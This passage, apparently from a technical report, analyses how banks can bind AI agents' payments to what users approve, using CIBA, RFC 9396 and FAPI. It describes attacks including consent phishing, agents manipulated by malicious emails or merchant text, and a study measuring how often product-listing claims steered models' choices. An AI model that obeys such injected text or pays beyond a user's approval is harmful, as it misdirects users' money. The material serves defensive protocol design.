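  "id_token": "eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiJ9..."
}
```

The client should treat the missing field as a failure, discard the token and revoke it if the bank allows that. By then the user has approved too much. A bank could let the client catch the problem earlier by repeating the accepted details in its first response, since CIBA lets profiles add fields there. If the details were missing, the client would never collect the token.

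Even if the client signs the request, the server can verify the signature over the whole JWT and still ignore the part it doesn't support. The token it issues would then allow any payment, even though the signed request was for only one.

A published example shows how easily this combination arises. *Financial-grade API* (Tonge, Heenan and colleagues, 2019), a draft profile of CIBA for banks, includes a signed and encoded sample request with the scope "openid payments" and an extra parameter, payment_intent, for GBP 165.88 to ACME Inc. The sample is older than RFC 9396, but a server that doesn't support payment_intent would handle it the same way and ask the user to approve payments in general.

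At least one scheme, the Australian identity network ConnectID, now combines the two standards. *ConnectID FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication Profile 1.0 Implementers' Draft 2* (Postnikov, 2026) requires authorization_details when a client uses CIBA to authorize an online card payment. In the draft's example, a customer pays AUD 222.22 to Byron Bay Cookies. The details identify the merchant only by name, without an account number.

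The same draft also misnames a CIBA parameter. Its tables list request_expiry, but the correct name is requested_expiry. The server must ignore the incorrect name, so a client built from the tables would get a different time limit from the one it requested, with no error.

### What the protocol makes single-use

The client may send the same auth_req_id to the token endpoint many times while the user is deciding, but the identifier becomes invalid after one successful token response. An agent therefore can't use it to get a second access token from the same approval.

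The rule doesn't limit how often the agent uses the access token or what it does with a refresh token.

| Item | What CIBA requires |
|---|---|
| Signed request | A unique identifier, but no explicit rule that the server must refuse a second copy |
| auth_req_id | Invalid after one successful token response |
| Access token | No limit on the number of uses |
| Refresh token | No limit on the number of uses |

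The auth_req_id and the access token also have separate lifetimes. In the sample messages from Fernandez and colleagues, expires_in is 120 seconds for both, so if the user approves at the last moment, the agent can still send a payment order almost four minutes after the original request. The sample response also includes a refresh token, which could let the agent send one much later still. The bank has little reason to issue a refresh token for a single payment.

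If the token response is lost, the client can't redeem the identifier again and has to ask the user for a new approval. This is inconvenient but creates no risk of paying twice, because the agent never received the token.

Two separate requests for the same invoice are more dangerous. Each gets its own auth_req_id and prompt, and both are valid under CIBA. A user who taps "approve" on both prompts, thinking the first tap didn't work, has approved two payments.

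### The FAPI profile of CIBA

FAPI, originally short for Financial-grade API, is a family of OAuth profiles for high-risk services such as banking. A profile selects from a standard's options and makes some of them compulsory. OpenID Foundation members approved the first Implementer's Draft of the CIBA profile, FAPI-CIBA, by 52 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (Jones, 2019, *Implementer’s Draft of FAPI Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) Profile Approved*). The specifications page of the Foundation's *FAPI Working Group* still lists it as an Implementer's Draft, although the main FAPI 2.0 documents are final. The page also links to a working copy, so a bank that requires "FAPI-CIBA" from its suppliers should say which version it means.

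The text by Tonge and colleagues builds on FAPI 1.0. It adds these requirements, among others:

- The client must sign every authentication request.
- The signed request may be valid for at most 60 minutes.
- The server must support poll, may support ping and must not support push.
- Each request needs a "unique authorization context" or a binding message.

The 60-minute limit applies only to the signed request, not to the auth_req_id or the access token. A client can make the request valid for a much shorter time. The sample request by Tonge and colleagues, for example, is valid for five minutes.

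Tonge and colleagues don't define "unique authorization context". *FAPI CIBA Profile*, from the documentation for the login server idp-server, says a binding message is required only if the request has no authorization_details. This seems too lenient, because payment details need not be unique. Two requests to pay the same Merchant A invoice would have identical fields. Tonge and colleagues warn that a fraudster could start a request alongside a genuine one, using the same customer's identifier. If both requests are for similar access, only the binding message lets the customer tell them apart. Requiring both authorization_details and a binding message would be safer.

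The profile also lets the bank ask for a request_context, such as the location of the consumption device. In a redirect flow the bank can look for signs of fraud in the user's browser, but with CIBA it loses much of that information. The location is useful for a payment terminal, but for an agent in a data centre it gives the bank almost no information about whether the user is involved.

### The Stuttgart analysis

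Although FAPI-CIBA is still a draft, Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele at the University of Stuttgart formally analyzed its security, together with that of FAPI 2.0, in *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0 Family of Protocols*. The OpenID Foundation and the Australian Government paid for the work, according to the foundation's *Formal Security Analysis of FAPI 2.0 Message Signing, DCR, DCM and FAPI-CIBA* (2023).

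The researchers used a mathematical model of the web in which an attacker controls the network and can take over any browser, client or server. The attacker can build any message from the pieces it knows but can't break encryption or forge signatures. The researchers added a channel for push messages to the user's device to represent CIBA's prompt. Any number of users, clients and servers can run the protocols at the same time. The proofs contain more than 40 lemmas and run to more than 50 pages. The researchers wrote them by hand because no automated tool has such a detailed model of the web, so anyone who changes the protocol has to rework the proofs by hand too.

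While attempting the proofs, Hosseyni and colleagues found attacks. Three of them affect CIBA.

**Consent phishing.** Suppose an attacker builds a website that imitates the service running the user's agent. The user enters her identifier there, and the attacker submits it to the real service, posing as her. The real service shows the attacker a binding message, which the fake website then displays to the user. Her phone shows the real service's name and the same message, so she approves. The real service now holds a valid token for her bank account in a session that the attacker controls.

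The fake site never acts as a client towards the bank, so admitting only vetted clients may not keep the attacker out, as a contributor to the working-group issue *CIBA* pointed out. The remedy is for the consumption device to prove its identity to the user, or at least prove that it is near her phone, for instance by Bluetooth. Hosseyni and colleagues assumed that such a measure works and gave their model an authenticated channel between device and user. A proximity check can work with a laptop on the same desk, but an agent that runs on a remote server and asks for approval at night has no nearby device to check. In that case, displaying the payment details on the phone would help, because the user could notice a payee she doesn't know.

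In an identifier mix-up, a user types malice@as.com instead of alice@as.com, and the attacker who owns that address approves the request. The client then uses the attacker's account in the user's session. The FAPI working group decided that the protocol isn't meant to prevent this, and instead recommends more reliable hints. A language model that fills in the `login_hint` could make the same mistake or copy an address from a malicious email, which is another reason to use a stored ID token as the hint instead.

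In DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), one of FAPI's two methods for sender-constrained tokens, the client signs a small proof for each call with its own key. The specifications didn't require the resource server to accept each proof only once, so someone who could read a payment call, for example in a server log, could send its token and proof again. The proof covers the HTTP method, the web address and the token, but not the payment order in the body of the call. The resource server can prevent proof replay by issuing a single-use random value that the client must include in the proof.

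The working group made some of the fixes optional, and the researchers state that their results apply only to systems that have them. Such a system must use the one-time values, have a working defence against consent phishing, and ensure that a client sends a token only for resources managed by the authorization server that issued it.

Under those conditions, Hosseyni and colleagues proved four kinds of property. An attacker can't access an honest user's resources, log in as her at an honest client, or trick her into using the attacker's resources or identity. A party that signed a message can't later deny having signed it. The model omits refresh tokens, but its access tokens never expire, which the researchers consider at least as hard a test.

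### An authorized agent that exceeds its approval

Whether this proof protects the user from her own agent depends on the exact definition of authorization. In the simplified form that Hosseyni and colleagues give in their main text, it has three conditions. Whenever an honest resource server releases something that belongs to an honest user and that an honest authorization server manages:

1. The resource server has received a request with an access token.
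2. The authorization server's records tie that token to a particular key, client and user.
3. If the client is honest, the attacker can't learn what the resource server released.

The second condition concerns identities and keys, and doesn't include an amount, payee or number of uses. The researchers' overview of their model's mechanisms lists pushed requests, sender-constrained tokens and several kinds of signed message, but not `authorization_details`.

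Suppose the user approves a payment of EUR 123.50 and the agent orders one of EUR 1,235.00. The agent sends its own token and proves possession of the right key, so the first two conditions hold. The third also holds, as long as the client does not share the bank's response. A bank that carried out the altered order would therefore satisfy the definition, as would a bank that paid twice or let the agent use the same token to pay someone else.

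The proof doesn't protect the user against the wrong order, whether or not an agent influenced by a malicious email still counts as an honest client. If it doesn't count as one, the third condition doesn't apply, and the other two still hold.

Binding a token to the client's key protects an honest client if the token leaks, because whoever finds the token can't use it without the key. This protection fails if an agent hands over the key along with the token, or forwards someone else's orders under its own name.

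The analysis tests the goals that the working group set, so none of this is an error in it. *FAPI 2.0 Attacker Model* (Fett, 2025) defines the authorization goal as preventing attackers from accessing protected resources other than their own. The attackers Fett lists include someone who runs malicious websites, a dishonest authorization server, someone who controls the network, and people who read leaked requests in browser histories or server logs. All of them try to get access that the user never gave them. He does not list a client that the user has authorized but that then does more than she approved. Fett leaves anything outside FAPI's boundaries to the people who assess a particular system.

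The result on signatures is more useful against such an agent. If the client has to sign both its approval request and its later payment order, the bank can prove that the same client asked for approval of EUR 123.50 and then ordered EUR 1,235.00. That may settle who bears the loss, but to prevent it, the payment API has to compare the order with the approval before it pays.

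## Showing the user what is being approved

Comparing the agent's order with the approval protects the user only if the approval contains what she believed she was approving, and that belief comes from the text on her phone. In CIBA, the client supplies part of that text, the binding message, and developers can easily use it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

### A short code for two screens

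Fernandez and colleagues define the binding message as a readable identifier or message that appears on both the consumption device and the user's phone. They recommend including something like a random approval code, such as W4SCT. The user compares the messages on the two devices to check that the prompt on her phone belongs to the transaction she started.

Tonge and colleagues describe how this works at a payment terminal. The customer enters her identifier, and the terminal displays a code. Her phone also shows a code when it asks her to authorize the payment, and she checks that the two match. In a call centre, an employee could read the code out to the caller instead.

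A matching code shows the customer that the prompt came from the terminal in front of her and not from a stranger who entered her identifier somewhere else. The code doesn't have to describe the payment, because she knows which shop she is in and can read the amount on the terminal. In the sample request by Tonge and colleagues, the binding message is just S24R, and the payment details are in a separate field.

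### When the agent has no screen

When an agent reaches the payment step at three in the morning, the user has no terminal to look at, so she has nothing to compare with the code K7QF on her phone.

The agent could instead send the code through the chat app where she gave it the task. If she finds K7QF beside the request there, she has some evidence that the prompt came from her agent and not from a stranger who knows her phone number. This works only if the chat belongs to her agent. A service that imitates the agent's provider can pass on a genuine code, as in the consent phishing attack that Hosseyni and colleagues found. According to a comment in the working-group issue *CIBA*, the fake service can also copy the client's name and logo, so seeing them on the phone doesn't expose the imitation.

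A matching code also does not limit what her own agent can request. If the agent has copied an attacker's IBAN from a forged invoice, it will send the wrong IBAN with a correct code.

Some agents run on the same phone the user approves requests on. *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan, 2026), the IETF's guidance on approving one device's request with another, advises against using CIBA in that case. An ordinary OAuth redirect suits it better.

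Even with no second screen, the binding message has limited room for an explanation. The OpenID Foundation's CIBA specification recommends a relatively short message in a limited set of plain characters, since the devices may have small displays and the user has to compare the text by eye. By contrast, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the foundation, recommends CIBA for agents partly because binding messages let them provide "rich context about requested actions". This context would help users decide long after they had set the task.

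South is right that the user needs context, but the binding message is a poor place for it. The client writes the message, and CIBA doesn't require anyone to check whether it is true. If an attacker has manipulated the agent through a malicious email, a longer message gives the attacker more room to put persuasive text on the bank's approval screen.

### A specific message with a general token

Suppose a developer follows the idea of rich context but leaves out `authorization_details`. The important part of the request looks like this:

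```http
scope=openid payments
&binding_message=Pay Merchant A 123.50
```

The user's phone shows "Pay Merchant A 123.50", which is exactly what she wants, and she approves. The client receives an access token with the scope "openid payments". The agent then sends an order for EUR 900 to a different account:

```http
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
Authorization: Bearer G5kXH2wHvUra0sHlDy1iTkDJgsgUO1bN
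Content-Type: application/json

{
  "instructedAmount": { "amount": "900.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(another account)" }
}
```

The bank makes the payment. Every component has done what its specification asks, because none of them has both the message and the order.

| Component | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | The scope and the message | Whether the client may request "payments", and whether the user approved |
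| User | The message | Whether she wants to pay Merchant A |
| Payment API | The token and the order | Whether the token is valid and has the scope "payments" |

The authorization server treats the message as display text. It may log the message, and the log will later show that the user agreed to something else, but there is no reason for the server to put the message in the token.

Copying the message into the token wouldn't solve the problem, because the payment API would have to work out from a line of text that 123.50 is in euros and which account belongs to Merchant A. RFC 9396 is designed to avoid this by putting such details in structured fields.

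With the `authorization_details` object for the same payment and no "payments" scope, the payment API can compare the two IBANs and amounts and refuse the order. The user might see the same words on her phone in both cases, so she can't tell from them whether the bank will enforce what she reads.

### When the message and the details disagree

Adding the details creates a new risk, because the request now describes the payment twice. Suppose the client sends this:

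```http
scope=openid
&binding_message=Pay Merchant A 123.50
&authorization_details=[
  {
    "type": "https://bank.example/types/single-payment-v1",
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
    "instructedAmount": { "amount": "1235.00", "currency": "EUR" },
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
    "creditorName": "Merchant A",
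    "reference": "Invoice 2041"
  }
]
```

Each parameter is valid on its own, but the request may be wrong because of an attack or because the model misplaced a decimal point in one of them. The result depends on what the authorization server shows the user.

| The phone shows | What the user sees | What the token allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the message | 123.50 | EUR 1,235.00 |
| Only the details | EUR 1,235.00 | EUR 1,235.00 |
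| Both | Two different amounts | EUR 1,235.00 |

If the phone shows only the message, strict enforcement at the payment API makes things worse for the user. The agent orders a payment of EUR 1,235.00, the order passes the API's check because it matches the approval in every field, and the bank pays. If the user later disputes the payment, the bank's records will contain a structured approval for the full amount that appears to come from her.

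Showing both the message and the details leaves the user to notice the contradiction, and she may well trust the friendlier line at the top. A server could try to compare the two automatically, but it would need to recognise amounts written as "123.50", "123,50 €" and "about a hundred and twenty", in every language its customers use.

Keeping descriptions out of the binding message is simpler. CIBA lets the authorization server reject an unsuitable message with the error `invalid_binding_message`. A bank could accept only four-character codes that mix letters and digits, such as K7QF, and reject messages like "Pay Merchant A 123.50". An all-digit code such as "1235" is risky because a user could mistake it for an amount.

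### Building the screen from the approved details

The authorization server should build the approval screen from the same `authorization_details` that it will put in the token. For the payment to Merchant A, it would work like this:

1. The server validates the request and stores the details as one record.
2. The user chooses the account to pay from, and the server adds it to the record.
3. The server creates the final confirmation screen from the stored record, using a fixed template for this authorization details type.
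4. The user's approval refers to that exact version of the record, for example by its hash.
5. The server issues the token from the record and doesn't go back to the client's request.

If the record changes after the confirmation screen appears, its hash no longer matches and the server must not issue the token.

The resulting screen could look like this:

```text
Pay EUR 123.50

To account       DE02 1001 0010 9307 1186 03
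Name given       Merchant A (not verified)
Reference        Invoice 2041
From             Current account ending 4417

Requested by     Example Agent, today at 03:12
Code             K7QF

[ Decline ]      [ Approve ]
```

The template should cover every field that affects the payment. If someone later adds an execution date to the definition but doesn't update the template, the agent could set a date that the user never sees. If the server won't display a record containing a field that the template lacks, the omission will show up during development.

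The rule also applies to scopes. For the request with the scope "payments" and no details, an accurate screen would read "Allow Example Agent to make payments from your account". The user would probably, and rightly, hesitate to approve that.

Even a screen built from the details contains text that the client wrote. `creditorName` and `reference` accept free text, so a manipulated agent could write "Refund, approve to receive" in the reference. The server should limit the length of these fields, forbid line breaks and links, label each field, and set its text in less prominent type than the amount. If the bank can look up the account holder's name for the payee's account, it should display that as well.

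Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the screen make clear who started the request, why, and what will happen if the user approves. The authorization server can get the first from the client's registration and the last from the authorization details, but it can't determine why an agent wants to pay. If the agent gives a reason, such as that this is the invoice for last week's delivery, the screen can include it, labeled as the agent's claim. The claim must never replace the amount or the payee.

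They also say that the option to decline should be the default or about as prominent as the option to approve. A notification with a large "Approve" button and no account number would undermine all of this, so the notification should only open the full approval screen.

South describes a comparable arrangement for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects language models to external tools. A tool server can send the user to a trusted web page for a payment, so that the sensitive step doesn't pass through the agent's client. The party that runs the page, not the agent, decides what the user reads.

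For the software release, the screen should show the release names that the server looks up from the digests, such as "checkout 4.18, replaces 4.17".

### Prompts that nobody asked for

Even when the approval screen is accurate, the user doesn't choose when it appears. CIBA lets a client start a request without any action by her, so anyone who can make a client do this can make a prompt appear on her phone. Tonge and colleagues warn that an attacker could start unsolicited requests on large numbers of phones, particularly if the client identifies users by something widely known, such as a phone number.

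Kasselman and colleagues call the broader problem cross-device consent phishing. The attacker starts a request and gets the user to approve it, so he doesn't need to steal a password, and even strong authentication on the phone doesn't help. In one of their examples, the attacker sends requests to everyone on a list, and most people ignore them but a few approve. In another, an administrator gets repeated prompts at night and approves one by accident while trying to stop them. In a third, the victim refuses several strange transactions, then approves one that a caller posing as the bank's fraud department has told her to expect.

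CIBA offers user codes to guard against such prompts. A user code is a secret, such as a PIN, that the user knows and the authorization server can verify. The client must include it in the request before the server will send anything to her phone. The code is different from her password and only authorizes the server to send the prompt.

User codes are poorly suited to background agents. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the client to store the code and require it to ask the user each time. An agent that needs the code while the user is asleep would have to wake her or break the rule by using a stored code. They suggest exempting clients that established a secure session with the user before the request, and an agent's provider may qualify if the user logged in to assign the task. A user code would also do little to protect the user from her own agent if the agent could read the code in their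 conversation.

A single-use identifier works better. The user logs in to her banking app and requests one, which the app displays, for example as a QR code. She gives it to the client, which puts it in the `login_hint_token` to identify her. She could do this when assigning a task to an agent. If the bank accepts no other hint from that client and keeps the identifier valid until morning, the agent can trigger one prompt for the task, and a stranger who knows her phone number can't trigger any.

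Tonge and colleagues strongly recommend identifiers of this kind, but concede that the extra effort may force banks to accept a stored ID token instead, which the client can use repeatedly. They also warn that a method of identifying customers may suit one channel but not another. For example, a QR code on a club card may be acceptable at a payment terminal under a security camera, but not in an online shop.

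Simultaneous requests are harder to handle because the user can distinguish a fraudster's request from a similar one of her own only by the binding messages. Where this risk is unacceptable, Tonge and colleagues propose that the phone either read the code from the other device, for example by scanning it, or generate a temporary identifier at the start.

The FAPI working group discussed similar ideas in the issue *CIBA Binding Messages*: tying the two devices together for a short time, or using near-field communication or a scanned barcode so that nobody has to compare text. The person who opened the issue preferred to pass a token in the `login_hint_token` at the start of the flow, and put the matter on hold. Scanning is fairly clearly unsuitable for an agent on a remote server, because there is no second device to scan.

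The bank can show all open requests together. If two prompts arrive for Invoice 2041, the app should list both on one screen with their times and accounts, because in separate notifications the second would look like a repeat of the first.

Kasselman and colleagues require anyone who implements a cross-device flow to assess the risks and choose mitigations, and they recommend proximity checks wherever possible. They consider CIBA less exposed than the OAuth flow in which users copy a code from a television to a phone, but still open to an attacker who knows or guesses a user's identifier. For a background agent, some of their mitigations work much better than others:

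| Mitigation | Use with a remote background agent |
|---|---|
| Proximity between the two devices | Not available, because the agent has no device near the user |
| Logging in before the request | Useful if the client sends requests only for tasks that a logged-in user assigned |
| Requests only from trusted devices or networks | Useful against strangers, but not if the agent itself is compromised |
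| A limit on prompts per client and user | Stops floods, but not a single well-timed request |
| A code sent to the phone, which the user enters at the client | Confirms that she is involved, but she has to be awake |
| User education | Helps somewhat, and isn't enough on its own |

Logging in first and limiting the number of prompts seem the best starting points, since neither needs a second device. The limit should apply per task as well as per hour, because an agent rarely has a good reason to ask about Invoice 2041 five times.

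The approval screen should tell users to decline any request they didn't start and weren't expecting. This advice is less reliable with agents, because a user with a busy agent half-expects requests all day and may mistake a fraudulent prompt for a genuine one. If the screen names the task, such as paying Invoice 2041, she can check whether she asked for it.

### What the user can check

Every measure so far ends with a user reading a screen. Kasselman and colleagues doubt how much this can contribute, because users have expertise elsewhere and are poorly equipped to judge whether a request comes from where it seems to. They cite research showing that education reduces the risk of phishing, but add that even well-trained users can find a careful attack practically indistinguishable from a genuine request.

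Kasselman and colleagues summarise a 2022 formal analysis by Helmschmidt of a draft of the Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol, another protocol for delegating access. The analysis showed that a "careful user" can prevent an attack of this kind, at least in theory. The proof assumes that the user is careful, so it doesn't show how many of a bank's customers would be. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread and warns of reflexive approval, which would make the assumption even weaker.

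It makes sense to ask the user to check only the details she can. She knows roughly what she owes Merchant A, so she has a fair chance of noticing a wrong amount if it is large and in her usual number format. Even then, she could mistake 1,235.00 for 123.50, because both begin with the same four digits. She almost certainly doesn't know the merchant's 22-character IBAN.

The bank can make that comparison for her. It knows which accounts she has paid before, so it can show "You have not paid this account before" above the buttons. If she pays the merchant every month, the warning is strong evidence of a false invoice. It is much weaker evidence when the merchant is new, because a genuine first payment also triggers it.

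### A truthful request for the wrong purchase

An agent can still ask the user to approve a purchase she wouldn't have chosen, even if the binding message is only a code, the approval screen accurately shows what the token authorizes, and she reads the screen carefully.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies this problem in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). AP2 uses three signed records, called mandates. The Intent Mandate states what the user wants to buy, the Cart Mandate lists what the merchant will sell, and the Payment Mandate authorizes the payment for that cart. The signatures prove that nobody altered these records, but not that the agent chose the right product.

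The researchers ran AP2's unmodified reference software locally, with 51 fictional users. They assumed an honest user and an honest agent, and a dishonest merchant who controlled the free text and the order of items in its own responses, as well as the contents of any cart it signed. They tested whether the merchant's text could mislead the agent in three ways:

| What the merchant's text changed | Trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
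|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment credentials the agent looked up | 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| The contents of the signed cart, which no longer matched the listing | 50 | 56% | 42.3% to 68.8% |
| Which of two displayed products the agent recommended | 90 | 73.3% | 63.4% to 81.4% |

The first two attacks gave the agent instructions. The third only made a factual claim about the products, for instance that the cheaper one was no longer available, and the agent reasoned from that claim to the choice the attacker wanted. Training an agent to ignore instructions in product listings doesn't address this attack, because the claim isn't an instruction.

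These rates are not averages for shopping agents. The researchers reworded the first two attacks over three rounds, raising their success rates from 32% to 90% and from 14% to 56%, and the table shows the final round. The rates for those two attacks are from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample agents' default model, while the rate for the third is from its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the older model, the third attack succeeded in only 23.3% of trials.

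Results also varied widely between models. Across 17 Google models, the factual claim succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed it in 41.1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 followed it in only 1.2%, often resisting by checking the claim with the merchant or declining to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can evidently learn to resist, but capability alone doesn't ensure it, since the claim succeeded in 67.1% of trials with the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

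The way the text arrived also mattered. When the researchers pasted the sentence into Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. It recommended the costlier one in all 12 trials where it fetched the same sentence from a web page, which is how shopping agents normally get product information.

### The proposed defence and its limit

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which mostly ignores the wording of the listing. To protect the credentials, it gives the agent a single-use token tied to the logged-in session, the cart and the merchant, instead of letting it name a user. To protect the cart, the software records each product and price when the agent displays them, and later rejects a cart with an extra item, a different price or another payee. In the tests, these checks blocked the first two attacks and rejected no legitimate purchases.

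The checks can't catch the third attack, because the cart contains a real product at its displayed price. They accepted all 68 carts that the researchers tested from successful attacks.

A-VIP therefore adds a spending rule. If the user has set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request, the software asks the user to confirm. The rule flagged all 68 carts. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice. The user had set no budget in those 16 cases and had set one in the other eight.

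Louck and colleagues write that a budget removes the unnecessary prompts without reducing coverage. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that purchases within budget need no confirmation. If a user sets a budget of EUR 200 and the merchant's text moves the agent from a EUR 90 product to a EUR 180 one, the user isn't asked to confirm the purchase. A tight budget would catch the change, but the user would have to know the right price in advance.

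The paper acknowledges that the rule depends on the user actually reviewing the prompt. The experiments involved no human subjects, so the 68 out of 68 figure refers only to prompts shown, and nobody knows how many of those purchases a real customer would have stopped. The rule also misses a promoted product if it is also the cheapest, and an unwanted accessory if the merchant has bundled it with the product as a single item.

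### What applies to OAuth approvals

The study didn't test RFC 9396 or CIBA, so its success rates don't transfer to a bank that uses them. Its attack on credentials depends on an AP2 function that accepts a user identifier chosen by the agent. In the payment to Merchant A, the agent doesn't need to look up payment credentials, because the user picks the paying account on her phone and the authorization server adds it. The closest equivalent is an agent that puts the wrong person's identifier in `login_hint`. That person would receive the prompt and may approve it, but this doesn't give the agent that person's account details.

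Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's optional constraints, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, to successful cart-altering attacks on 27 models. The list of payees stopped all 634 redirected payments. A maximum equal to the displayed price of $349 stopped all 534 inflated payments, each for $401.35. An `authorization_details` object with an exact IBAN and amount would let a payment API check the payee and amount too, provided the user approved the correct values.

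Neither constraint helps if nobody fills it in. In AP2's sample for purchases that the user confirms in person, the agent leaves the constraints empty, and the software treats an empty list as no violation. An optional amount in a payment type has the same weakness.

The maximum amount limit also allowed all 597 carts with an added item, because the total hadn't changed. A bank's payment type has the same gap, since EUR 123.50 to Merchant A is the same payment whether it buys what the user wanted or something else. To cover the goods, the type would need a field for the order, such as a hash of an itemised order signed by the merchant. The authorization server could then fetch the order, check the hash and list the items on the phone. A-VIP's method of recording the displayed products wouldn't be enough here, because it relies on an honest agent to make the record.

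Listing the goods may help the user notice the wrong product, but it doesn't reveal the false claim that led to it. If the agent has been wrongly told that the cheaper model is unavailable, the screen will accurately show the more expensive model, its price and the payee. AP2 at least has a signed record of what the user originally asked for, whereas an `authorization_details` object contains the action the client requests. A bank normally doesn't know the user's instruction or what else the merchant sells.

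The user therefore has to compare cheaper alternatives before the payment request, in the shop or in the conventional software around the agent. That software could show her the product she asked for beside the one the agent chose, with both prices from the catalogue. The client should ask the bank for approval only after she has picked one.

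## Enforcing the approval when the agent acts

After the user approves the payment to Merchant A, the agent's client collects an access token and sends a payment order to the bank's payment API. The API must check that the order matches the one she approved, so it needs the approved details from a source that the agent can't alter.

### Getting the approved details to the payment API

OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests (Lodderstedt et al.) requires the authorization server to make the approved details available to the resource server and describes two ways to do so.

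One way is to put them in the access token. The token is then a JWT that the authorization server signs, and the details are one of its claims (the JWT term for fields). For Merchant A, the contents might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://bank.example/payments",
  "sub": "24400320",
  "client_id": "example-agent",
  "exp": 1791342960,
  "approval_id": "7c1f9e52-3b0a-4d86-9a57-e2c4180bd6f3",
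  "cnf": { "jkt": "NzbLsXh8uDCcd-6MNwXF4W_7noWXFZAfHkxZsRGC9Xs" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://bank.example/types/single-payment-v1",
      "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
      "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
      "instructedAmount": { "amount": "123.50", "currency": "EUR" },
      "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" },
      "creditorName": "Merchant A",
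      "reference": "Invoice 2041"
    }
  ],
  "debtorAccount": { "iban": "(current account ending 4417)" }
}
```

The `debtorAccount` claim holds the account that the user chose on her phone, and `cnf` identifies the client's key. The bank adds `approval_id`, which isn't part of RFC 9396, so that the payment API can recognise tokens from the same user decision.

This token reaches the API through the agent's client. The agent can read the token, but changing any part of it invalidates the signature.

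The other way is token introspection. The access token is a random string with no content, so the payment API sends it to the authorization server. The server's reply, which the agent never handles, shows whether the token is still active and includes the same `authorization_details` array.

A signed token avoids one introspection call per payment, but its signature stays valid after the bank revokes the token. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) requires resource servers to verify revocation as well as validity, integrity and expiry, so a bank that follows it can't rely on the signature alone. A signed token also shows the client the user's account number unless the bank encrypts it. Introspection is therefore the better choice for single payments, where one extra call adds little overhead.

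With either method, the type in the token has to match the type that the API expects, character for character. The examples in RFC 9396 use two different types for the same payment, `payment_initiation` in the request and `https://scheme.example.com/payment_initiation` in the sample token. A payment API written from the request example would reject the sample token. That is safe as long as the developer then corrects the name rather than changing the code to accept any type that ends in "payment_initiation".

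### The check

The payment API can run this function on every order:

```python
ORDER_FIELDS = {"instructedAmount", "creditorAccount",
                "creditorName", "reference"}

def pay(order, token, proof):
    # 1. Validate the token and the client's proof of its key
    claims = validate(token, proof)

    # 2. Find the object that permits this kind of action here
    matches = [d for d in claims["authorization_details"]
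               if d["type"] == SINGLE_PAYMENT
               and PAYMENTS_API in d["locations"]
               and "initiate" in d["actions"]]
    if len(matches) != 1:
        refuse("no single matching approval")
    approved = matches[0]

    # 3. Refuse missing and unexpected fields
    if set(order) != ORDER_FIELDS:
        refuse("missing or unexpected field")

    # 4. Compare every field with the approval
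    for field in ORDER_FIELDS:
        if order[field] != approved[field]:
            refuse(field + " differs")

    # 5. Record the execution and pay, once
    return execute_once(claims["approval_id"], approved,
                        claims["debtorAccount"])
```

The `validate` function covers the signature or introspection, the issuer, the audience, the expiry time and revocation.

A lookup in this code fails with an error if the approval lacks a field, or if the token has a "payments" scope but no details. The API must treat every such error as a refusal. If a developer changed the lookups to return an empty value instead, an order with an empty reference would match an approval with no reference.

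Step 4 can compare whole values only because the single-payment type allows one value per field. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary sets of details, and that simple object comparison is unreliable for most types. In one of their examples, permission to write includes permission to read, so a literal comparison would refuse a permitted request. Each type therefore needs its own comparison code.

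Step 5 uses the approved object for the payment, not the order. The two match by then, but JSON text can contain the same field twice, and two programs may read different copies. If the payment system read the order, an agent could send both "123.50" and "1235.00" as the amount. The API might compare the first with the approval while the payment system paid the second.

For the software release, the deployment API has to hash the build it receives and compare the result with the approved digest. If it only checked the digest in the agent's call, an agent could send the approved digest with different files.

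### Running the check on altered orders

Suppose the agent tries several orders with the token for Merchant A:

| What the agent sends | Result |
|---|---|
| EUR 1,235.00 to Merchant A | Refused in step 4, because "1235.00" isn't "123.50" |
| EUR 123.50 to another IBAN | Refused in step 4, because `creditorAccount` differs |
| The approved payment, then EUR 40.00 to Merchant B | The API makes the first payment and refuses the second in step 4 |
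| The approved payment with an execution date added | Refused in step 3, because the approval has no such field |

The API compares every order with the one approved object, so a second order can pass only if it is an exact copy of the first. The API therefore needs no special rule for the added payment.

None of these results depends on the agent's honesty. The API has two inputs, the approval from the authorization server and the order from the agent, and the agent controls only the order. The API therefore refuses an altered order, whatever led the agent to send it. An agent can still fail to pay or pay late, but it can't widen the approval.

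The check depends on the bank keeping the authorization server's signing key secret, because anyone who steals the key can write their own approvals. The bank also has to run the check on every route to a payment. If an older endpoint for batch payments accepts any valid token, an agent can send the EUR 1,235.00 order there.

### Ten identical payments

An exact copy of the approved order passes steps 1 to 4 every time, and RFC 9396 does not limit an approval to one use. The RFC's sample token response for a EUR 123.50 payment includes an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token.

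If the bank records nothing, ten matching calls move EUR 1,235, the same sum as in the altered order that the API refused. One call a second for the token's full hour would move EUR 444,600, if the account held that much.

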